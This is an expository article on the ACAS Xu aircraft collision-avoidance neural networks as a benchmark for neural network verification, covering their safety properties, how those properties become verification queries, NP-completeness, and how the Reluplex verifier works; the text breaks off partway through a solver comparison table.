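# The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks as a benchmark for neural network verification

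## What are the ACAS Xu networks, and what does it mean to verify one?

The ACAS Xu networks are 45 small neural networks that advise an unmanned aircraft whether to turn, and how sharply, to keep clear of another aircraft. Engineers built them as an early prototype for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft in a family of systems under development for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) defined ten safety properties for these networks and checked them with a verifier, a program that tries to prove a statement about every input a network could receive. Other groups then ran their own verifiers on the same networks and properties, which became a standard benchmark for neural network verification.

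### The lookup table

Large airliners already carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which instructs pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Its many hand-written rules extend both flight paths in a straight line and assume that the pilot responds after five seconds, which real pilots do not always do. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed an air traffic controller's conflicting instruction. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its instructions, but its rules did not allow it to.

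Their article describes the intended replacement, ACAS X. Its designers write a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and specify how bad each outcome would be, instead of writing rules about what to advise. A computer then works out the best advice for every situation in advance. The result is a table of numbers, which the onboard system reads once per second.

The model is a Markov decision process. It has states (the positions and velocities of the two aircraft), actions (the possible advisories), a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and costs. A near mid-air collision costs a great deal, an alert costs a little, and reversing an earlier alert costs something extra. A method called dynamic programming then finds the cheapest action in each state. It starts at the moment of a possible collision, where the model fixes the costs directly, and works backwards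 in time. For a state s and an action a it computes

Q(s, a) = cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the minimum over the next actions a′. In words: the price of acting now, plus the average price of what follows if the system keeps choosing well. One backward sweep takes account of every possible trajectory without listing any of them.

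For the manned version, which advises only climbs and descents, the table took about 300 MB. ACAS Xu can also advise turns, and the horizontal table is much larger. It describes an encounter between the *ownship*, the aircraft that carries the system, and the *intruder*, the aircraft it must avoid, by seven variables:

| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder (feet) |
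| θ | angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading (radians) |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading (radians) |
| v_own | speed of the ownship (feet per second) |
| v_int | speed of the intruder (feet per second) |
| τ | time until loss of vertical separation (seconds) |
| a_prev | previous advisory |

There are five advisories: clear of conflict (COC), which lets the aircraft carry on, and weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. The table holds a *score* for each advisory at each of 120 million grid points, or 600 million numbers. At four bytes each, they take up 2.4 GB, even after engineers thinned the original table by a factor of 180. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain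 that this was too large for existing avionics, for which they put a comfortable size at under 120 MB. Modern hardware has the memory, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive.

### From one table to 45 networks

The compression work had begun two years earlier, in 2016, when Julian, Lopez and colleagues tried two methods in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. The first was to exploit symmetries and repetitions in the table, but the most faithful version still needed 813 MB, and even the least faithful needed 173 MB. The second was to train a neural network to reproduce the table. The network had seven inputs, six hidden layers, five outputs and about 600,000 parameters, which fit into 2.4 MB. Training took four days on four graphics processors.

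ACAS Xu's sensors are noisy, so it averages the scores over several plausible states before it picks an advisory. The network therefore had to reproduce the scores, not just the winning advisory. Ordinary squared error worked poorly as a training loss, because in many states the best two scores are close together and a small numerical error swaps their order. Julian and colleagues instead used an asymmetric loss that more heavily penalized errors that made the best advisory look worse or another look better. Among the states where the table calls for a turn, the network then chose the table's advisory 90–94% of the time, compared with 72–74% with plain squared error.

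Over the whole table, the network's best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07% of states, but the error rate among turning advisories was higher, at 6–10%. Even so, in about 1.5 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was lower with the network (1.272 × 10⁻⁴) than with the table (1.546 × 10⁻⁴). Julian and colleagues suspect that the network's smooth function interpolates better than the table lookup, which uses the nearest grid point.

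Speed was the remaining problem. The large network took about 50 times as long as a table lookup, and with up to 30 intruders nearby the system may need hundreds of evaluations within one second. Removing connections did not help enough, and removing 60% of them doubled the errors. So Julian and colleagues trained a separate small network for each combination of previous advisory and τ. Five previous advisories and nine values of τ (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds) make 45 networks, only one of which has to run for any given state. Each took about two hours to train.

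In simulation, the first such array was less safe than an updated version of the table, with a near-collision probability of 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ compared with 1.472 × 10⁻⁴. Two changes to the training data lowered the array's probability to 1.451 × 10⁻⁴. One removed an abrupt penalty that a smooth function could not imitate, and a formula added it back after the network had run. The other accounted for the adjustments that the system makes to scores in flight. The final array still reversed its turns slightly more often than the table did. The networks tested were similar to the benchmark networks but not identical, since the 2018 paper describes hidden layers of 45 units and the published networks have 50.

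*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports less favorable results for five of the published networks, which it compared with the tables of the 2020 ACAS Xu standard. The networks agreed with 92–99% of the clear-of-conflict entries but with only 57–70% of the entries that call for a turn. Some of that gap is probably not compression error, because the networks were imitating a different table. The prototype's table had 120 million states altogether, while the standard's tables have about 90 million for each previous advisory.

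The published networks all have the same shape. Each takes the five remaining variables (ρ, θ, ψ, v_own, v_int), passes them through six hidden layers of 50 units, and returns five scores. The advisory with the lowest score wins. Every hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before, adds a constant called a bias, and applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x). The parameter count follows directly:

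- input to first hidden layer: 5 × 50 weights + 50 biases = 300
- five steps between hidden layers: 5 × (50 × 50 + 50) = 5 × 2,550 = 12,750
- last hidden layer to scores: 50 × 5 + 5 = 255

Each network has 13,305 parameters, which take up about 53 KB at four bytes per parameter. All 45 networks together have 598,725 parameters and take up 2.4 MB, the same as the single large network they replaced.

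### What a verifier decides

Simulation covers millions of encounters, but the five inputs are continuous, so a bad region could lie between any two samples. Verification covers every input in a given region. A *verification query* combines an input region, usually a range for each of the five inputs, with the negation of the condition that the scores should meet. The verifier must determine whether any input satisfies both.

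Suppose a network must not advise COC when an intruder is close ahead and approaching. The input region is then a box of short distances, small angles and suitable speeds. The negated condition is that the COC score is less than or equal to each of the other four. If the network must instead advise COC, a violation occurs when any of the other four scores drops below COC's, so the verifier has four alternatives to rule out. Each of the benchmark's ten properties, φ1 to φ10, can be written as one or more such queries. An *instance* is one property paired with one network and a time limit.

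The verifier's answers use terms from logic. *SAT* (satisfiable) means that the verifier found an input that violates the property, which anyone can check by running the network on that input. *UNSAT* (unsatisfiable) means that no such input exists, so the property holds. UNSAT is harder to check because it comes with no example to run.

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports that a false property is true. It is *complete* if it decides every instance, given enough time. Neither quality is very useful alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but decides nothing, while one that declares a property true after testing a million random inputs is quick and often right but not sound.

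Without the ReLUs none of this would be difficult. Weighted sums of weighted sums are still weighted sums, so the whole network would collapse into one linear formula, and linear programming, a standard and fast technique, could settle the query. The trouble comes from the bend at zero. Take one hidden unit whose incoming sum is z = x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Then z can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and two cases are possible:

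- *active*: x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, and the unit's output is x₁ − x₂
- *inactive*: x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, and the unit's output is 0

Within each case, the unit is linear. A verifier can therefore solve the two cases separately, each with its extra inequality, and report UNSAT only if neither has a solution. This is called *ReLU splitting*. Splitting n units produces 2ⁿ cases, so splitting all 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network would produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of these cases are impossible because their inequalities contradict one another or the input region, and much of the skill in building a verifier is in discarding them early.

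Only an *unstable* ReLU, one that could be either active or inactive according to the computed bounds, needs a split, which doubles the number of cases. If x₁ lies between 0.6 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.5, then z is at least 0.1, so the unit is always active and needs no split. Crude bounds can make a unit appear unstable even though it never changes state.

The same example suggests another approach, *input splitting*, in which the verifier cuts the input region into smaller boxes and checks each one. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds and fewer unstable units. Some instability remains, because the line x₁ = x₂ runs diagonally through the square and always crosses some box. This is often not a problem, because the verifier only needs bounds on the scores that are tight enough to exclude a violation, and it can get them while some units are still unstable.

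### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues argued that deciding such queries for ReLU networks of any size is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

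The hardness half rests on a translation from 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them together. To turn a formula into a network, give each variable an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Negation is 1 − x. A clause becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃),

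which equals 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The output adds up the clauses, and the query asks whether it can equal the number of clauses. It can exactly when the formula has a solution, as long as the inputs really are 0 or 1.

Network inputs, however, can be fractions. Katz and colleagues added a small group of units per input to force values close to 0 or 1, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that it does no such thing: it lets every value between 0 and 1 through. The consequence is easy to see. Set every input to 1/3. A plain variable then contributes 1/3 to its clause and a negated one 2/3, so every clause adds up to at least 1 and counts as satisfied, even in a formula that contradicts itself. Their repair uses the expression

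ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, and the query now demands that it be zero for every input.

Sälzer and Lange also fixed the other half of the proof, which shows that the problem is in NP. The original argument was to guess a violating input and run the network on it, but it did not rule out that the input might need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is active or inactive. This leaves a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time and which has a solution of manageable length if it has one at all. The problem is therefore NP-complete, as originally claimed, although the first proof was flawed.

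The difficulty remains even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, as Sälzer and Lange prove. It disappears if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, because the number of cases then has a fixed limit too. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a network with exactly 300 ReLUs is hard to verify, although the limit there is 2³⁰⁰ cases, far too many to check one by one. The translation from 3-SAT also needs one network input for every variable in the formula, and an ACAS Xu network has only five inputs.

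## What do the ten safety properties require?

Each of the ten properties consists of an input region, a condition on the scores and a list of networks. Katz and colleagues label each network with two numbers. The first indicates the previous advisory, in the order COC, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right, and the second indicates the rank of its τ value, starting from the lowest. N2,3 is therefore the network for a previous advisory of weak left and the third-lowest τ, 5 seconds.

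The table gives distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. Angles are measured counterclockwise, so a positive θ puts the intruder on the left. If a row omits an input, that input can take any value in its full domain, which is listed under φ7. If a row gives only one bound for an input, the other bound is the edge of that domain.

| Property | Plain meaning | Input bounds | Condition on the scores | Networks |
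|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Distant, much slower intruder: COC must not score very badly | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | COC is at most 1,500 | all 45 |
| φ2 | Same situation: COC must not be the worst advice | as φ1 | COC is not the highest | all with a previous advisory other than COC (36) |
| φ3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: do not advise COC | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | COC is not the lowest | all except N1,7, N1,8 and N1,9 (42) |
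| φ4 | Intruder close ahead, flying the same way but slower: do not advise COC | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1,000; 700 ≤ v_int ≤ 800 | COC is not the lowest | as φ3 (42) |
| φ5 | Intruder very near and approaching from the left: turn hard right | 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400; 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400 | strong right is the lowest | N1,1 |
| φ6 | Intruder far away, well off the nose, on an opposite heading: advise COC | 12,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 62,000; 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ π or −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.7; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | COC is the lowest | N1,1 |
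| φ7 | Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −π ≤ θ ≤ π; −π ≤ ψ ≤ π; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | neither strong left nor strong right is the lowest | N1,9 |
| φ8 | Large vertical separation, intruder behind, ownship turning weakly left: keep turning or advise COC | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π; −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1; 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | weak left or COC is the lowest | N2,9 |
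| φ9 | Slow intruder approaching from the right, ownship turning weakly right: switch to a hard left turn | 2,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 7,000; −0.4 ≤ θ ≤ −0.14; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.01; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 150; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 150 | strong left is the lowest | N3,3 |
| φ10 | Intruder far away on the left, on an opposite heading: advise COC | 36,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ π; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.01; 900 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | COC is the lowest | N4,5 |

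### How much each property demands

φ1 is the only property about the size of a score. In its region the intruder is so far away that, even if the two aircraft flew straight at each other, they would need at least 44 seconds to meet. COC is the sensible advice, but φ1 doesn't require it. It requires only that COC's score stay at or below 1,500, and a network could manage that while giving a strong turn a lower score still. φ2 covers the same region and concerns rank: COC must not have the highest of the five scores. Here too the network may advise a turn, as long as it rates at least one of the turns no better than carrying on.

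φ3 and φ4 forbid COC outright. In both, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead. The two aircraft in φ3 approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from meeting. The ownship in φ4 is catching up with a slower aircraft at 200 to 500 feet per second, which leaves between three and nine seconds. Any of the four turns satisfies either property, including a turn in the wrong direction.

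The other six properties each concern a single network. φ5, φ6, φ9 and φ10 require one particular advisory throughout a region of inputs. *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example from MATLAB's maker, MathWorks, classes these four as robustness requirements because the advisory must stay the same for all inputs within the bounds. φ8 allows two advisories, and φ7 allows three because it rules out only the strong turns.

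Katz and colleagues wanted to check that the system does not advise needless turns, that its alerts are consistent within a region, and that it does not give strong alerts when τ is high. Properties φ6 and φ10 fit the first aim, φ5 and φ9 the second, and φ7 the third.

The short descriptions in the original paper are often much broader than the formal bounds. The paper describes φ6 as requiring COC whenever the intruder is "sufficiently far away", and MathWorks paraphrases it as a rule for aircraft more than 12,000 feet apart. But the bounds exclude every intruder within 40 degrees of the ownship's nose, so a proof of φ6 doesn't cover an intruder 13,000 feet dead ahead. They also admit only intruder headings within 0.3 degrees of directly opposite the ownship's. The encounters that remain pose hardly any danger, because if both aircraft fly straight, an intruder ahead of the ownship passes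 at least 7,700 feet to one side, and one behind it is already moving away. φ10 also restricts headings narrowly, to a band just under 0.6 degrees wide. The original description of φ8 doesn't mention that the intruder is behind the ownship.

### φ3 as a query

A verifier cannot use the bounds of φ3 as they stand, because the networks do not take feet and radians. Before training, their designers subtracted a mean from each input and divided by a range, so that the five inputs had similar sizes. The bounds need the same conversion:

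normalized value = (value − mean) / range

DNNV's *Examples*, the documentation of a toolkit that runs different verifiers on the same property, gives the constants and the missing upper limits. For the lower bound on distance the calculation is (1,500 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = −0.3035. The full conversion is:

| Input | φ3 bounds | Mean | Range | Normalized bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 1,500 to 1,800 | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | −0.3035 to −0.2986 |
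| θ | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0 | 6.2832 | −0.0095 to 0.0095 |
| ψ | 3.10 to 3.1416 | 0 | 6.2832 | 0.4934 to 0.5 |
| v_own | 980 to 1,200 | 650 | 1,100 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| v_int | 960 to 1,200 | 600 | 1,200 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

The normalized bounds match those in CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for a platform that also passes one specification to several verifiers.

*SpecRepair* (2021), a paper on repairing networks that violate their specifications, writes the one-sided bounds literally, with infinity at the open end. Read that way, φ3 would also cover aircraft flying at any speed above 980 feet per second, far outside the range on which the networks were meant to work. DNNV and CAISAR both end these bounds at the edge of that range.

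The negated condition is that none of the four turns scores lower than COC. With x for the normalized inputs and y for the scores, the query asks whether any input satisfies

- −0.3035 ≤ x_ρ ≤ −0.2986
- −0.0095 ≤ x_θ ≤ 0.0095
- 0.4934 ≤ x_ψ ≤ 0.5
- 0.3 ≤ x_own ≤ 0.5
- 0.3 ≤ x_int ≤ 0.5
- y_COC ≤ y_weak left
- y_COC ≤ y_weak right
- y_COC ≤ y_strong left
- y_COC ≤ y_strong right

together with the equations that tie y to x: the weighted sums of each layer and the 300 ReLUs. The signs ≤ mean that a tie for the lowest score counts as a violation. The competition files follow the same convention of describing the violation: according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a specification there defines a counterexample.

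φ1, φ2 and φ4 likewise need one query each. φ5, φ9 and φ10 need four, one for each rival to the required advisory, and φ6 needs eight because it has two separate ranges of θ. φ7 needs two, one for each strong turn. For φ8 there are three: weak right, strong left or strong right would have to score lower than both COC and weak left.

A verifier can also avoid the separate queries by building the condition into the network. MathWorks does this with the identity

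max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a),

which computes the larger of two numbers with one extra ReLU. Its version of the networks reverses the sign of every score, so that the highest one wins. For φ3 it applies the identity three times to reduce the four turning scores to their maximum, and the verifier then has to show only that this maximum always exceeds the score for COC. The price is three more ReLUs on top of the 300.

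### The limit of 1,500

The networks' outputs are normalized too, but φ3 needed no conversion on that side. All five scores share the same mean and range, so the conversion leaves their order unchanged, and φ2 to φ10 depend only on order. φ1 compares a score with a fixed number, which does have to be converted. MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* gives the constants as a mean of 7.52 and a range of 373.95, so the limit becomes

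(1,500 − 7.52) / 373.95 ≈ 3.991.

CAISAR's file for φ1 gives the limit of 1,500 as 3.9911256459 on the network's output scale. The rounded constants give 3.9911218, a difference of little more than a thousandth of a point on the original scale. If a verifier compared the raw output with 1,500, it would be checking a limit of about 561,000 points, and its proof would be almost useless.

Even when correctly converted, the limit is lenient, at nearly 1,500 points above the mean score. Katz and colleagues do not explain why they chose it. In normalized units, φ1's distance bound of 55,947.691 feet is exactly 0.6, and its two speed limits are 0.45 and −0.45. Katz and colleagues probably picked these round numbers first and then converted them to feet and feet per second.

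### How much of the input domain the properties cover

φ7 covers the whole domain, so its bounds can serve as a yardstick for the others. A region's share of the domain is the product of its shares of the five input ranges. For φ3 this is

(300 / 60,760) × (0.12 / 2π) × (0.0416 / 2π) × (220 / 1,100) × (240 / 1,200) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁸.

Someone who drew inputs at random from the full domain would need about 40 million draws, on average, to land in this region once. The same calculation for every property gives:

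| Property | Share of the full input domain |
|---|---|
| φ1, φ2 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| φ3 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| φ4 | 0 (1.4 × 10⁻⁶ of the slice where ψ = 0) |
| φ5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| φ6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| φ7 | 1 |
| φ8 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| φ9 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| φ10 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

φ4 has no volume because it fixes ψ at exactly zero. Only four inputs are free, which also leaves a verifier that splits the input region with one dimension fewer to cut. Strictly read, the property does not apply to an intruder whose heading differs from the ownship's by a hundredth of a degree.

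φ6 has a small oddity of its own. Its distances run up to 62,000 feet, 1,240 feet beyond the limit in φ7, and the share in the table counts only the part inside the domain.

These shares measure volume rather than how often aircraft get into such situations, and a small region close to a collision may matter more than a large one far from it. Still, the shares show that most of the properties constrain little of each network's behavior. Five networks (N1,1, N1,9, N2,9, N3,3 and N4,5) have a property of their own among φ5 to φ10. Only φ1 to φ4 apply to the other 40, and these cover about 0.02% of the domain, nearly all of it in the distant region of φ1 and φ2. N1,9 is the only network with a property that covers every input, and that property rules out only strong turns.

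The sizes also roughly indicate difficulty, since a larger region usually leaves more ReLUs unstable. Reluplex ran out of time on φ7, for example. But a verifier can stop as soon as it finds a violation, so a property with a large region can still be quick to check.

### 171, 180 or 186 instances

Papers that use this benchmark disagree about how many instances it has. The original selection gives

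45 + 36 + 42 + 42 + 6 = 171,

where the first four numbers are the networks tested for φ1 to φ4, and the 6 stands for φ5 to φ10 on one network each. Later work often dropped the exceptions. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) describes φ1 to φ4 as properties expected of all 45 networks, which makes 4 × 45 = 180 instances, and *Marabou 2.0* (2024), which presents a successor to Reluplex, also reports on 180. The competition adds φ5 to φ10 and arrives at 186. A result "out of 180" therefore leaves out six of the original instances and includes 15 that Katz and colleagues never ran: nine for φ2 and three each for φ3 and φ4.

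Katz and colleagues do not say why they left out N1,7, N1,8 and N1,9 for φ3 and φ4. They probably did so because COC is reasonable advice there. These networks apply when the previous advisory was COC and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for another 60, 80 or 100 seconds. The two aircraft pass each other within one second in φ3 and within nine seconds in φ4, so they would be far apart by the time they could be at the same altitude.

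This explanation is incomplete, since by the same reasoning COC would be acceptable at a τ of 40 seconds, yet N1,6 satisfies both properties. Katz and colleagues may have followed what the lookup table advises. The reasoning also doesn't depend on the previous advisory, but the original selection includes the networks for 60 seconds and more when the ownship is already turning. The properties may hold for those networks because they are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, as Katz and colleagues observed when they studied φ2.

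The added instances for φ3 and φ4 are violations. In MathWorks' run over all 45 networks, both properties fail on N1,7, N1,8 and N1,9 and hold on the other 42. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) separately found violations of φ3 on N1,7 and N1,8, in a hundredth of a second each.

The evidence for φ4 is slightly less clear. MathWorks lists the intruder's speed as 0 to 400 feet per second instead of 700 to 800, so its results may concern a different region. However, *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) also reports networks that violate φ4. These must be among the three networks that the original paper omitted, because Reluplex had already proved the property on the other 42.

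The method in that paper divides the input region into pieces within which no ReLU changes state, and searches them one at a time. For every network that violates φ3 or φ4, it found a violation in the first piece it examined. These six instances are therefore among the easiest in the benchmark, and a verifier that solves them has found an input where the network advises COC and is probably justified in doing so.

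MathWorks found violations in five of the nine added instances of φ2 (N1,2 to N1,6) and proved the property in the other four. This brings the total to 11 violations among the 15 additions.

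## How did Reluplex check the properties, and what did it find?

Reluplex stands for "ReLU with simplex". Katz and colleagues extended simplex, a standard algorithm for linear programming, to handle ReLUs without splitting every one into cases. They decided 166 of their 171 instances in about ten days of computing time. The property held in 130 instances and failed in 36, and the program ran out of time on the other five.

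### The simplex tableau

Simplex decides whether a set of linear equations has a solution in which every variable stays within its lower and upper bounds. It keeps the equations in a *tableau*, where each row expresses one variable in terms of others. The variables on the left-hand sides are *basic* and the rest are *nonbasic*. Simplex also keeps a current value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations but may break the bounds, and the algorithm corrects them with two operations:

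- *update*: change the value of a nonbasic variable and recompute the basic variables that depend on it
- *pivot*: swap a basic variable with a nonbasic one, by solving the row for the nonbasic one

A basic variable cannot change directly, because its row determines its value. If it is out of bounds, simplex first pivots it out of the left-hand side and then updates it. The variable that takes its place must be able to move in the needed direction without leaving its own bounds. If the row has no such variable, there is no solution. Suppose u = v + w must be at least 5, while v and w have already reached their upper bounds of 2. Then u cannot exceed 4, so the answer is UNSAT. If every variable is within its bounds, the answer is SAT.

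Most of a verification query fits this format. The network's weighted sums are linear equations, and the input region is a set of bounds. Comparing two scores requires one extra variable. For example, y_COC ≤ y_weak left becomes d = y_COC − y_weak left, with an upper bound of 0 on d.

### Two variables for each ReLU

The simplex tableau cannot represent a ReLU directly, because max(0, x) is not linear. Reluplex therefore gives each hidden unit two variables. The *backward-facing* variable z_b is the weighted sum that enters the unit, and the *forward-facing* variable z_f is the unit's output. The tableau does not link the two, though z_f cannot be negative. A separate list records the pairs for which z_f should equal max(0, z_b). For an ACAS Xu network, the list has 300 pairs.

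Reluplex first runs simplex, ignoring the list. If simplex finds no solution even with fewer constraints, none exists for the real network either, and the answer is UNSAT. Otherwise, the solution usually violates the ReLU constraint for some pairs, for example with z_b = −1 and z_f = 3. Reluplex then picks one of these pairs and repairs it by setting either z_f to max(0, z_b), which is 0 here, or z_b to z_f, which is 3. Only a nonbasic variable can change directly, so the repair may need a pivot first.

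A repair can push other variables out of bounds. Simplex corrects those, which may break other pairs, and the process repeats. If all bounds and all pairs are satisfied, the current values describe a real run of the network, and Reluplex has found an input that violates the property.

Repairs can only help to find violations. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes Reluplex as a form of branch and bound, a general method that divides a problem into cases and discards those that cannot contain a solution. In this description, the repairs are a heuristic search for a counterexample. The run ends if the search finds one, but a failed search does not prove that the property holds. That proof has to come from the linear equations and the bounds, usually after some splitting.

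### An example without a split

Katz and colleagues illustrate the procedure on a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output y. The first unit receives x and the second receives −x, and the output adds the two results:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For an input between 0 and 1, the output equals the input. The query is whether an input in [0, 1] can give an output in [0.5, 1]. The answer is obviously yes, but Reluplex has to find it by calculation.

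Call the variables of the first unit p_b and p_f, and those of the second q_b and q_f. The starting tableau is

- a₁ = −x + p_b
- a₂ = x + q_b
- a₃ = −p_f − q_f + y

The variables a₁, a₂ and a₃ have lower and upper bounds of 0, which forces each equation of the network to hold. All variables start at 0.

| Step | x | p_b | p_f | q_b | q_f | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
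| 1. Update y to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ = 0.5 |
| 2. Pivot a₃ with p_f, reset a₃ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p_f ≠ max(0, p_b) |
| 3. Repair the pair: update p_b to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₁ = 0.5 |
| 4. Pivot a₁ with x, reset a₁ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₂ = 0.5 |
| 5. Pivot a₂ with q_b, reset a₂ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

After step 2, all variables are within their bounds, so plain simplex would stop there and report a solution. But the first unit has an incoming sum of 0 and an output of 0.5, and a ReLU would output 0. Step 3 repairs this pair, and the last two steps update the input and the second unit to match. The second pair needs no repair, because max(0, −0.5) is 0. Reluplex stops with x = 0.5 and y = 0.5, without having split into cases for whether each unit is active or inactive.

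### When Reluplex splits

In a larger network, repairing a pair can break a bound, and restoring the bound can break the same pair again, so the repairs can repeat in a loop. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair, including the pivots that prepare for them, and splits a ReLU into two cases when its count reaches five, a number Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. In the inactive case z_b gets an upper bound of 0, and in the active case it gets a lower bound of 0. Reluplex then continues with each case separately.

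This rule concentrates the splits on the ReLUs that repeatedly need repair. It also guarantees that the program eventually stops, because there are only 300 ReLUs to split and each allows only a few repairs before its split. The guarantee requires simplex to pick its pivots in a way that prevents endless loops. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* treats the repair limit as an adjustable parameter that determines how lazily the algorithm handles ReLUs. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that the worst case is still exponential, because Reluplex may end up splitting every ReLU.

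### Tightening the bounds

Reluplex can also settle a ReLU without a split, by using tableau rows to tighten the bounds on its incoming sum. *Verification of Machine Learning Programs* (Katz, 2018) gives the example of a row x = y + z, where y ≥ 1 and z ≥ 1 raise the lower bound of x from −2 to 2. If x is the incoming sum of a ReLU, a linear equation can then permanently replace that unit.

In general, a row x = Σ cⱼxⱼ gives the lower bound

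x ≥ Σ (cⱼ · lower bound of xⱼ, where cⱼ > 0) + Σ (cⱼ · upper bound of xⱼ, where cⱼ < 0),

and the upper bound follows in the same way with the roles reversed. These calculations take time, so simplex programs usually do few of them. For Reluplex they are worth the cost, because each ReLU it settles could otherwise double the number of cases. It tightens the bounds of one variable after every pivot, and those of the whole tableau once every few thousand pivots.

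The method works best right after a split, which introduces a new bound that can spread through the network. Suppose a unit's output p_f lies between 0 and 1, and a unit in the next layer receives s = 1 − 2p_f. Then s lies between −1 and 1, so the second unit is unstable. If Reluplex splits the first unit, then in the inactive case p_f is 0 and s is 1, so the second unit is active and needs no split. In a network with 50 units per layer, one split can fix many later units as active or inactive in this way.

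Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs, or 30 out of 300, settled the rest. In a later lecture, Katz gave the share as 20% for lazy splitting before further refinements. Even 30 splits allow about a billion (2³⁰) combinations in theory, but many can be ruled out early because the choices within them contradict one another.

Reluplex detects a contradiction when a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound. It then abandons the current case and traces which split caused the conflict. If it has made eight nested splits and the fifth caused the conflict, it can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth at once, without exploring their alternatives. This technique, *conflict analysis*, comes from programs that solve logical formulas.

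### Comparison with general-purpose solvers

Before checking the ten properties, Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five existing programs. CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat are *SMT solvers*, which combine logical reasoning with arithmetic. Gurobi is a commercial solver for linear programs, including those in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each program had four hours for each of eight simple queries on two arbitrarily chosen ACAS Xu networks. For each query, the program only had to determine whether a certain score could reach a certain value. These queries are unrelated to properties φ1 to φ8.

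| Solver | Queries solved | Times for solved queries (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 8, 2, 7, 7, 93, 4, 7, 9 |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
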